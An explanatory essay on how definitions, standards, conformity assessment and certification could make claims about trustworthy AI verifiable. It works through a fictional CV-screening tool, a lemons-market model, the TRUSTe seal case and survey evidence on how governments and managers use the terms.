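# Common definitions, standards and certification for trustworthy AI: the case for them and what stands in the way

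## How definitions, standards and certificates work together

AI is trustworthy when its makers or operators can show that it has properties people rely on, such as safety, fairness, security and transparency. Sources differ on which properties to include and what each one means. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has a seven-item list, from validity and reliability to fairness. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness more briefly as the "ability of an AI system to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", a definition that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in its glossary.

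Something can be verified only if somebody writes down what is expected of it, and somebody checks it against those expectations and reports the result. The expectations are usually written as a standard, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define in their shared drafting rules as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, with rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). The checking is called conformity assessment, which means showing that something fulfils stated requirements. A certificate is an independent body's written statement that it fulfils them.

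### One claim in five steps

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and picks applicants for interview, and describes it as "fair" in its brochure. An employer with thousands of applicants would like to know whether it can rely on that claim. This example and its figures are fictional.

The company must first define the property. ISO defines fairness as treatment, behaviour or outcomes that respect "established facts, beliefs and norms" and don't result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. This doesn't tell a programmer what to count. ISO's definition of bias is more helpful because it refers to a "systematic difference in treatment" between groups, which a tester can measure. The company decides to compare the shares of female and male applicants that the software shortlists. The software passes this test, but it might have failed if the company had chosen another definition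 of fairness.

Once a term has been defined, someone can write a requirement that uses it. "The software shall shortlist women and men at similar rates" is too vague, because two honest people can disagree about what "similar" means. The ISO/IEC drafting rules allow a standard to include only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and they exclude subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Sufficiently fair" would be excluded for the same reason. A better draft is "The lower of the two shortlisting rates shall be at least X per cent of the higher."

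The same rules favour performance requirements over design requirements. In ISO/IEC's example, the drafter should specify how stable and strong a table must be, rather than demand four wooden legs. For the CV software, a design requirement might be a ban on reading applicants' names. That is easy to check, but the software could still infer an applicant's sex from membership of a women's football club, so the ban would not guarantee the intended result. A requirement about shortlisting rates addresses that result directly and lets the engineers choose how to achieve it.

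The next step is to set a value for X and choose a test to measure the rates. Suppose X, the pass mark, is 90 per cent, and the test uses 2,000 past applications, half from women and half from men, all from people whom recruiters had judged fit for the job. The software shortlists 200 of the men (20 per cent) and 184 of the women (18.4 per cent). The women's rate is 92 per cent of the men's, so the software passes.

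The software passes, but on thin evidence. With samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the women's rate as a share of the men's runs from about 77 to 110 per cent, so a second laboratory with a different 2,000 applications could easily fail the same software. A usable procedure must specify how many applications the tester needs, where they come from and what to do with a result near the pass threshold. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics and have laboratories report how much their results vary between runs.

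Somebody has to decide how much difference a hiring tool may show, because neither the definition nor the test yields the figure of 90. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard should not set that limit, because the tolerable error depends on the use. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. In their scheme, a horizontal standard (one for all sectors) specifies the measure and the method, and a document for a single sector sets the threshold. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft such documents, draws a related distinction between requirements for the thing being assessed, methods for a particular activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole. In the CV case, the 90 per cent threshold is a requirement, the procedure for sampling applications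 is a method, and the rules cover who assesses the tool and how often.

An assessor now has a requirement, a method and a number to work with, and can run or review the test, look at the company's records and decide whether the software meets the requirement. Without these, no one could offer the employer more than an opinion of the software. The assessor may well decide that the software fails. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, counts a demonstration that something falls short as a possible outcome.

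If the software meets the requirement, the assessor or the company can issue a statement saying so. A careful statement would be narrow, such as "Version 4.1 of the software, used on English-language applications for office jobs, met the requirement in March." In the vocabulary, the range of objects or characteristics that a statement covers is its "scope of attestation". This statement would not cover an employer who uses version 4.1 to hire nurses from Spanish-language CVs, or one who has installed version 4.2, if the company retrained the software in between. To keep a statement valid as things change, assessors systematically repeat the assessment, which is called surveillance. The body that issued the statement can also suspend or withdraw it. Even a valid statement does not by itself give the employer a contractual or legal guarantee.

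### Who does the assessing

How much weight the employer should give the statement depends a good deal on who checked the software. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that supplies the thing being assessed, or is itself being assessed, does the work. The CV company's own test team is a first party, and so is an outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the thing, like an employer who tries the software before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations as second parties, along with regulators who apply consumer protection laws. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the thing.

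The definition of a third party depends on control and interest, so a certifier can qualify even when the company being assessed pays for the assessment. The vocabulary has a separate term, "impartiality", for whether the certifier stays objective.

The ISO/IEC drafting rules require international standards to be written so that a supplier, a buyer or an independent body can assess conformity with the same text. This is convenient for small companies, which can start by assessing themselves. It also means that a claim of conformity does not by itself show who made the assessment.

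### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

Brochures often use these words as if they were interchangeable. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary each has its own job.

| Term | What someone does | In the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determines one or more characteristics by following a procedure | A laboratory runs the 2,000 applications and reports a ratio of 92 per cent |
| Inspection | Examines the thing and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | A specialist tries out the recruiter's screen and judges whether a person can overrule the ranking |
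| Audit | Gathers relevant information and evaluates objectively how far the thing fulfils requirements set beforehand | An auditor goes through the company's records to see whether staff repeated the test after each update |
| Certification | States, as an independent body, that the thing fulfils the requirements | A certifier issues a certificate for version 4.1 |
| Accreditation | States, as an independent body, that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent | The national accreditation body confirms that the certifier is fit for this kind of work |

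Testing, inspection and audit produce findings. Certification comes afterwards, once someone has reviewed the findings and decided that they are good enough. A laboratory's report of 92 per cent is therefore not a certificate, and a company that advertises "independently tested" software has not said whether the results were good enough. In the vocabulary, a statement by the company itself that they were is called a declaration, while a statement by a second party has no special name. A declaration and a certificate may rest on the same test, but different people are responsible for the conclusion.

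When an assessment examines a claim, ISO/IEC call it verification if the claim is about something that has already happened, and validation if it is about an intended future use. For example, a vendor's claim that its hiring software shortlisted women and men at nearly equal rates last year calls for verification. If the vendor adds that the software will do the same in a customer's hospital, that claim needs validation, and the evidence can only make it plausible.

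Some people in AI policy use these terms differently. NTIA reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations, whereas under the ISO/IEC scheme a company can carry out an internal audit. NTIA also treats an audit as broader than conformity assessment, since an auditor may measure an AI system against the general traits of trustworthy AI, whatever its maker has claimed. A buyer who hears that a system has "passed an audit" needs to ask who audited it and what they measured it against.

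Accreditation applies to the assessors, not to the software they assess. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment for AI from the European standards bodies, describes a structure with five levels. At one end is the thing under assessment, together with the standards it has to meet. Next come the detailed rules for assessing that kind of thing, then the general standards for the type of assessment, then the competence requirements for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. At the other end are the accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom. These bodies must meet their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and they recognise one another's work through international agreements.

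The definition of certification does not require a certifier to be accredited. An unaccredited firm that is independent of the CV company can issue a certificate, but the employer then has only the firm's own word that it is competent.

### What a certificate can be about

A certifier can look at an organisation's processes, at a product or at a person's competence. The employer with the CV software would learn something quite different from each.

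A certificate for a management system covers how a company runs its work, such as whether someone is responsible for fairness, whether staff test new versions before release, and whether anyone follows up complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main standard of this kind for AI, and certifiers follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The CV company could hold such a certificate and still sell software that falls below the 90 per cent line, because the auditors would check its testing procedures but would not have to measure shortlisting rates themselves.

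A product certificate covers the software itself. ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that issue these certificates, and it also covers the certification of services and individual processes. CEN/CENELEC prefer it as the basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems, the category to which the main duties in the EU's AI Act apply, though their report uses the February 2024 text of the Act. A product certificate comes closest to answering the employer's question of whether this tool treats applicants fairly, provided that its scope matches the employer's use.

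A certificate for a person covers what they know and can do, and the certifier follows ISO/IEC 17024. An AI auditor might earn one by passing an examination. The terminology was settled only recently. The marked-up edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) shows that an earlier definition of "accreditation" would have applied equally well to certifying people, and that ISO/IEC narrowed it to the assessment of assessors.

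"ISO certified" on a brochure could refer to the company's management system or to a product, and sellers do not always say which. In either case, another organization did the certifying, because ISO writes standards but does not certify.

### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Drafters of standards use a few ordinary verbs as technical terms. A standard for CV software might contain these four sentences:

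- The provider shall record the shortlisting rate for each group.
- The provider should repeat the test every three months.
- The provider may use artificial applications in the test.
- Small numbers of applicants can produce unstable rates.

Under the drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which a provider has to meet without deviation to claim conformity. A company that keeps records for women and not for men therefore does not conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable, though they don't rule out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility or an ability. Drafters keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or the building rules of an earthquake-prone country. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) uses "should", "may" and "can" in the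 same senses in its style manual, a passage of which appears in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*.

These verbs determine whether anyone can certify against a document. If a document uses only "should", the CV company could ignore every line without breaching it, because each recommendation leaves other choices open. A certifier has to conclude whether the company has fulfilled the requirements, and such a document has none. Someone who runs a certification scheme can get round this by rewriting the recommendations as requirements in a new document. The certificate then attests conformity with the new document, so a reader who wants to know what the certificate means has to read that one.

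A document with an ISO or IEC number may be a full International Standard, a Technical Report or a Technical Specification. Technical Reports are not allowed to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. Technical Specifications can include requirements, but they cover matters where support for a full standard is missing or the technology is still developing.

### The main bodies, and where legal force comes from

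Six bodies account for most of the documents in this field. ISO and IEC work through national members and have a joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, with members from the EU countries and from neighbours such as Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards that support the AI Act. IEEE is a professional association of engineers that publishes its own standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and guidance, including a voluntary risk management framework for AI, but is not a regulator.

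The documents these bodies publish are voluntary. ISO and IEC state in their drafting rules that a document does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, and they forbid drafters to write legal requirements into it. The obligation usually comes from a contract or from legislation that refers to the document. If the employer puts the 90 per cent requirement into the purchase contract, the CV company must meet it, even if no law covers fairness in shortlisting.

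When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members must give it national status and withdraw national standards that conflict with it, but companies can choose whether to follow it. The law can encourage them to do so. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, the duty to comply with the law remains, but the burden of proof changes. A provider that uses a different method has to justify it in detail.

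## The argument for common terms and tests

Advocates of common terms and tests usually argue that buyers could compare products, suppliers could reuse evidence and spend less on selling abroad, contracts and laws would be easier to enforce, and developers would earn more for being careful. These claims depend on different conditions. For example, a shared glossary helps buyers compare products, but it does little for careful developers unless somebody also catches the careless ones.

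### Comparing products

In the CV example, the software shortlisted 18.4 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men, so the women's rate was 8 per cent lower. A supplier could instead report that the software rejected 81.6 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men, which makes the women's rate only 2 per cent higher. An employer who reads "8 per cent" in one brochure and "2 per cent" in another would probably prefer the second product, although the two could be identical.

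A common definition of the measure would solve that problem, but for many AI products it would not be enough, because the result also depends on how testers run the test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to report the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria and the procedure they used to draw out the behaviour. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that two laboratories may also seem to measure the same risk of misuse while assuming different threats. If one has a novice attacker in mind and the other an expert, their scores can't be compared directly.

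Certificates can be just as hard to compare. In April 2024 a University of Toronto working group warned that buyers would not be able to compare certifications unless governments first said what certification was for. The group's report, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), mentions a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for "ethical AI", with some overlap and many differences.

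### Reusing evidence and selling abroad

A supplier with a well-documented test result could show it to a customer, an insurer, an investor and a regulator instead of answering a separate questionnaire from each. Investors already ask for evidence about AI systems before they invest, and insurers consider it when they decide on coverage, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, an article from the British trade body techUK.

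The savings are easiest to calculate for sales across borders. Suppose suppliers want to sell 200 systems in five markets. If each market requires its own assessment, they need 1,000 assessments. If all five accept the same one, they need 200. At an invented price of 50,000 euros per assessment, the total cost falls from 50 million euros to 10 million. A realistic arrangement would probably fall between the two, because countries differ in language and law. If each of the other four markets required a local supplement costing a fifth of a full assessment, the total would be 18 million euros.

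These savings depend on countries accepting each other's results, which a standard doesn't guarantee. Governments can also use technical standards to keep foreign products out, as Lane (2026) acknowledges in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST.

Evidence that satisfies one reader may also leave out what another needs. A corporate customer mainly wants to know whether a product will harm its own business, but its liability insurer also has to cover harm to contractors and the public. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf), therefore recommends that standards address harm to those people too.

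Another obstacle, according to the Toronto group, is that when several companies contribute to one AI product, an auditor may not know which of them should prove a given claim. The group wanted a model for AI similar to the one NIST published for cloud computing in 2011. NIST's definitions and model of the participants' roles gave companies a consistent way to identify who was responsible for what.

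### Contracts and laws

If a contract specifies an edition of a standard, a test and a threshold, instead of promising "fair" software, the parties can at least check whether the supplier met its terms. Similarly, a regulator can check compliance with a law that refers to a testable requirement.

The benefit of a standard depends on what it requires. NTIA warned that when a standard leaves companies a lot of flexibility, compliance does not guarantee that a company has managed its risks acceptably. In its view, separate legal rules have to set the norms. The Toronto group also thought that standards committees should not decide what society wants from AI. It argued that without direction from governments, committees would either overreach or leave too much to each company. *The Standards Metaphor* (2026), a law journal article, raises the related concern that talk of standards can obscure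 policy decisions.

A contract can also cite the wrong kind of document. The Toronto group reported that people were already assessing companies against guidance not written for that purpose, such as NIST's risk management framework. If a contract requires "compliance" with such guidance, a court has little to enforce.

### Rewarding careful developers

The claim that certification would reward careful developers goes back to an economics paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). It examines what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

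Suppose a good AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while a bad one is worth 40 and costs 20. Suppliers offer equal numbers of each. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, which is 70. That is less than the 80 it costs to make a good system, so the suppliers of good systems leave. Once buyers realise that only bad systems remain, they will pay no more than 40. Buyers and sellers lose the gain of 20 they would have shared on each good system.

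Akerlof's own model has a harsher result, in which no car sells at any price even though buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 across the cars. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p*.

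Now suppose a certifier charges 10 for a certificate. A good supplier needs a price of at least 90 to cover its costs. If all the good systems and a share *q* of the bad ones obtain the certificate, the average certified system is worth

(100 + 40*q*) / (1 + *q*)

Good suppliers return only if this is at least 90. Setting it equal to 90 gives 100 + 40*q* = 90 + 90*q*, so *q* = 0.2. If more than one bad system in five passes, good suppliers stay away, even though buyers still learn something from the certificate. A lower fee raises this limit, to one in three at a fee of 5. At a fee of 20, good suppliers would break even only if the certifier passed no bad systems.

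The fee doesn't keep bad suppliers out. At a price of 90, a bad supplier makes a profit of 60 with a certificate, compared with at most 20 without one, while a good supplier only breaks even. Bad suppliers therefore have a stronger motive to apply, so the test has to separate them from good ones.

No test separates good systems from bad ones perfectly. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a certifier who observes an AI agent's true risk plus a random error. The more confident the certifier wants to be, the larger the safety margin it has to demand below the permitted risk. In the example above, a stricter test would stop more bad systems but would also fail some good ones. If it failed one good system in ten, the limit on bad ones would drop from 20 in a hundred to 18, not counting the fees that the rejected good suppliers had paid. Some unsafe agents will still pass, so the paper calls for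 monitoring, liability and suspension after certification.

Website privacy seals show how badly certification can sort good applicants from bad. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems filled in sign-up forms and installed downloads to look for spam and spyware. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of sites without one. A certificate is informative only if good applicants obtain it more often than bad ones, but TRUSTe had certified 1.7 in every thousand trustworthy sites and 3.8 in every thousand untrustworthy ones. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, took its fees from the firms it certified, and had revoked two certificates in ten years.

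TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the finding, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules for the seal did not restrict spam or spyware, so the study doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied them, but consumers who took the seal as a general sign of safety were mistaken. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the case as a warning about certificates for agents. TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells a *Responsible AI Certification* with criteria from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's principles. A buyer would still need to know how strictly TrustArc checks that applicants meet them.

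Certification is one of several remedies for a lemons market. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing, and by 2024 the Toronto group could cite a company, Armilla AI, that sold reinsurer-backed warranties on AI models' performance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes another incentive for safety. If the firms that build products on a model bear the cost when it proves unsafe, its developer can charge them more for a safer model, and competition between those firms generally increases investment in safety. This works best when buyers can recognise a safer model. A bank might be able to run its own tests, but a small employer using a CV tool probably can't.

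### A proposal for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI and proposes independent certification as the remedy. Its publisher, the Digital Trust Council, has an interest in that conclusion. Catherine Feldman, who founded the council and co-wrote the paper, leads work to develop certifications for trustworthy AI, according to a Harvard University profile.

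The authors describe three gaps. Buyers and investors can't distinguish trustworthy systems from ones that only appear trustworthy. Evaluators test models and their outputs, but rarely study what happens to people once an organisation uses the system. Existing measures track harms avoided and reveal little about benefits. The authors think these gaps sustain one another, since a market can't reward what nobody measures. They say voluntary openness doesn't solve the problem because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses helps competitors and people who might sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids both risks.

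To see whether existing schemes fill the gaps, they scored ten of them on seven dimensions, using public documents. This is a selection from their table:

| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk management framework | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | None | Partial | None |
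| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification scheme | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer mark | Partial | Strong | Strong |

None of the ten schemes scores "strong" on impact, and only the Swiss label does so on market signal. The scores are the authors' judgements, and some are debatable. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" for market signal, although a company can show its certificate to any buyer. Existing schemes also score worst on what a new certificate would offer, which is convenient for the publisher.

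The evidence on investors comes from a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. While 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, only 27 per cent thought they had the expertise in house, and 14 per cent, about eight people, rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Reframe Venture, one of the organisers, had hoped for 100 responses and invited them through an open call in its newsletter, so investors who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe's research lead, also promotes the organisation's training and its tool for assessing AI companies. The survey gives some support to the claim that investors struggle to judge AI companies, but it doesn't establish that companies with stronger responsible AI practices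 do better financially.

The proposed certificate borrows from three other fields. Medicine ranks evidence from expert opinion up to systematic reviews of trials, and an AI certificate could likewise give more credit for stronger evidence. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, has four levels and lets a building make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Most people would accept a building that saves a lot of energy and only a little water, but an AI certificate shouldn't let good documentation make up for a medical system's dangerous errors. SOC 2, an audit standard for how service companies protect customer data, became nearly compulsory without a law because large customers began to demand it.

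SOC 2 is the most relevant precedent for the problem of demand. The paper acknowledges that this problem could defeat its plan, since many buyers choose on price, speed or brand. The Toronto group made the same point in 2024, when it described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". It argued that certifiers and developers would invest only if they expected customers, so it wanted governments to announce, even a year or two ahead, that they would favour certified systems in their own purchasing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) still considered the market too immature to certify the methods of firms that assess AI, or to accredit the firms themselves. The government chose to develop the profession's skills first. By June 2026 techUK reported that purchasing teams were beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation.

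### The case against standardising too early

A standard can spread a bad test as easily as a good one. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. It warns that certifying assessment methods now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification may also be too slow for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that AI capabilities shift significantly every few months. In a survey cited by the roadmap, certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. At that pace, a supplier may have replaced an AI system before its certificate arrives.

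One reply is to standardise in stages. Committees can agree early on terms and on what a test report must contain, because mistakes there are fairly easy to correct, and set test methods and pass marks later. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also raise the thresholds in regular revisions as measurement improves. This makes certificates from different editions harder to compare. But waiting also causes problems because, as the Toronto group observed, people without a suitable standard use an unsuitable document.

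Companies may also do the minimum needed to pass and stop. Suppose a supplier could raise the value of its good system from 100 to 130 by spending another 15. If buyers see only that the system passed, they will pay no more than before, so the supplier has no reason to spend the money. A single pass mark thus recreates the lemons problem among the products that pass. Papakonstantinou and colleagues blame current regulation for this effect and propose a certificate with several levels. Publishing the test scores would also help.

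Fixed costs favour large firms. If an assessment costs 100,000, a supplier with 10,000 sales must add 10 to each, as in the lemons example. A supplier with 2,000 sales must add 50, which is more than the gain of 20 from a good system, so it leaves the market however good its product is. The UK roadmap reports that many firms gave up on the Common Criteria because of the cost. Defenders of common standards can answer that paying for five different assessments hurts a small firm even more. Lane also cites NIST's view that shared norms help developers with fewer resources to innovate with confidence, but notes that there is no shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation or trust. For now, both sides rely mostly on reasoning and on examples from other industries.

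Letting schemes compete also has some value. If an assessor misses a serious fault one time in five, five assessors who err independently will all miss it only about once in 3,000 times. Mutual recognition removes that protection but means 800 fewer assessments. Having all assessors run the same standard test also removes much of it, since they are likely to miss the same faults.

But certifiers can also compete by being lenient. TRUSTe's rival BBBOnLine vetted applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, though the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, attracted few sites and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and requiring them to publish complaints. The Toronto group pointed to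 "regulatory markets", in which a government sets objectives and licenses private certifiers that compete to check whether they are met. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a similar pilot programme, in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet objectives set by the state.

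## How far definitions of trustworthy AI differ

Before two laboratories can run a common test, someone has to decide what it measures. People who seem to disagree about trustworthy AI may be using different words for the same thing, as when one company says "responsible AI" and another says "trustworthy AI" about the same practices. They may also be using one word for different things. A machine-learning engineer can use "bias" to mean a helpful assumption in a model's design, while an employment lawyer uses it to mean discrimination. A translation table resolves the first problem and a careful definition resolves the second, but neither helps much when people understand each other and want different things from the same system.

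### What five governments agree on

*Trust Issues*, a Georgetown University study (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), compared how governments and scientists use the vocabulary of trustworthy AI. The researchers read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and marked the passages about trustworthiness. For scientific usage, they started with 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021 and kept the 322,209 whose title or abstract contained at least one of 13 terms, most of them taken from NIST's risk management framework. They then reviewed the 50 most-cited papers of 2021 for each term, 650 in all, to see how scientists used it.

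Six terms appear in the documents of all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The differences lie in what each government asks for under these headings. This is how they compare on accountability and explainability:

| Country | Accountability | What people should be able to have explained |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Humans oversee the system; people it affects can challenge a decision and may get compensation | The result |
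| Canada | Humans can step in when effects are hard to reverse; a senior official answers for each government system | That AI is involved, how the system works, its training data and the result |
| Japan | Those able to limit the harm are responsible; people the system affects have a part in the process | The result, "case by case" |
| UK | People can challenge a decision; staff keep records that an auditor could use; data protection officers have named duties | That AI is involved, how the system works and the result |
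| US | A general commitment, without these details | How the system works and the result |

Suppose the CV company from the earlier example wants to sell its software to government departments in all five countries, and writes an explanation of why the software rejected a given applicant. That covers what the Australian and Japanese documents call for, but a Canadian official would also expect to read how the software works and what data it was trained on. The documents also differ on who should receive an explanation. Under the UK guidance, the recruiter who relies on the software and an auditor are both entitled to one, while a rejected applicant should be able to discuss the decision with "a competent human being". The US document calls for explanations to users and to "others, as appropriate", so the supplier would have to work out who else should get one.

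Definitions of fairness also differ. Australia, Japan, the UK and the US all connect it with discrimination. Canada relies on its older legal idea of procedural fairness, which gives an applicant the right to an impartial decision-maker, a decision without undue delay, a hearing and reasons. A table of shortlisting rates would be relevant to the other four governments, but a Canadian official could learn very little from it about whether these rights were respected.

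The researchers' priorities were different again. Accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the rarest in the research. In 2021, 14,812 publications mentioned reliability and 276 mentioned accountability. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the team identified AI papers with a classifier trained on computer-science preprints, and legal scholars who write about accountability often publish elsewhere. But most of the leading accountability papers also discussed the concept without proposing a way to improve accountability in a particular case. A committee writing a test for accountability therefore has much less to draw on than one writing a test for reliability.

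Word counts can also mislead because the same word can refer to different things. Nearly two-thirds of the 50 leading papers that mentioned bias used the word in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" in a neural network. About a third of the reliability papers were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine.

Toney-Wails and colleagues concluded that there was broad agreement and that governments could overcome the remaining differences. Their own research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had sounded more worried around the time of the UK's AI summit in November 2023, when it described the variation among the same five countries as "significant enough to potentially affect interoperability and technology sharing". Both can be right, because the agreement is about principles, such as that people deserve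 an explanation, while whether one country can use another's assessment depends on details, such as whether the file describes the training data. An official may send a file back over one missing item. Such details are easier to negotiate than principles, so optimism about closing the gaps is reasonable.

Neither publication examines a case where one country refused to accept another's assessment. The choice of countries also favours agreement. All five adhere to the OECD's AI principles, and they were deliberately chosen to include the US and close allies. China and the EU members are missing, and none of the research papers is from after 2021.

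More recent evidence from medicine fits the same pattern. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the public summaries of AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It finds that the principles of an international guideline for medical AI align strongly with regulators' frameworks, including the EU AI Act, but that the device summaries differ substantially in what they report about trustworthiness. The paper calls for a template with standard terms, definitions and minimum contents.

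### What British managers call it

The firm DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries for *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a report for the UK government. It also interviewed 30 leaders in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. When asked to choose a general term for AI that works and is used as intended, 38 per cent of survey respondents preferred "responsible AI", 28 per cent "trustworthy AI" and 20 per cent "ethical AI". Among those in medicine and health sciences, 38 per cent preferred "ethical AI".

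They were even less keen on the government's name for the process of checking such systems. Only 10 per cent preferred "AI assurance", against 30 per cent for "AI governance". One interviewee from a bank found "assurance" "too woolly" and liked "risk management" because the bank already had a department for it. (Risk has definition problems of its own, which official glossaries have not solved.)

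When Houghton and King asked what made the terminology hard to understand, 31 per cent of respondents cited a lack of international standardisation and 26 per cent a lack of clear definitions in the UK, while 6 per cent saw no barriers. Only half said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" differ in meaning. Respondents who described an audit tended to think of it as a formal process carried out by an outsider. But companies also audit themselves, so a manager who reads "we audit our software every year" may assume that the audit is independent when the supplier hasn't said so.

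These figures measure reported confusion. Houghton and King did not examine any assessments, so the survey can't show that one failed or cost more because two parties understood a word differently. The split over "responsible" and "trustworthy" may do little harm, since the interviewers found that people often used them interchangeably.

Attempts to separate trustworthy AI from related terms have produced new differences. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply "responsible AI" to the processes inside an organisation and "trustworthy AI" to systems with evidence to show the public that they meet agreed standards. In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025), responsible AI emphasises accountability and governance, ethical AI emphasises fairness and justice, and human-centred AI emphasises usability and human needs. That paper treats all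 three as parts of trustworthy AI or ways to achieve it, so someone who learned the terms from one of these papers would misread the other.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had the survey results, decided that companies needed help translating terms. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) announced a "Terminology Tool" that would define the main British and foreign terms and show how they relate. DSIT planned the tool with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and did not expect everyone to adopt standard language in the near future.

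DSIT drafted a questionnaire that companies could use to check their own management of AI, and received 65 responses to a consultation on it that closed in January 2025. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, respondents thought that technical terms and subjective questions would make it hard for non-specialists to answer accurately. They asked for simpler language and clear definitions. DSIT has since decided to work on guidance for smaller firms instead of publishing the questionnaire, mainly because one form could not suit companies of every size and role. The sample is small and self-selected, but the complaint concerns the accuracy of an assessment, which the earlier, larger survey did not address.

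Specialists have not agreed on terms for checking AI either. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from accounting to separate audits, which examine a system's outcomes, mostly after release, from assurance, which also covers the processes behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for both.

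The names of the properties and of the thing being assessed also have more than one meaning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" can mean protecting a system from hackers or protecting a country from the effects of advanced AI, and that "alignment" can mean alignment with one user or with society. It ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its priorities for cost-effectiveness. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that basic frameworks are inconsistent about where a model ends and a system begins. For the CV software, the boundary could determine whether a certificate covers only the component that scores applicants or also the screen on which the recruiter sees the scores.

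### Explainability and interpretability

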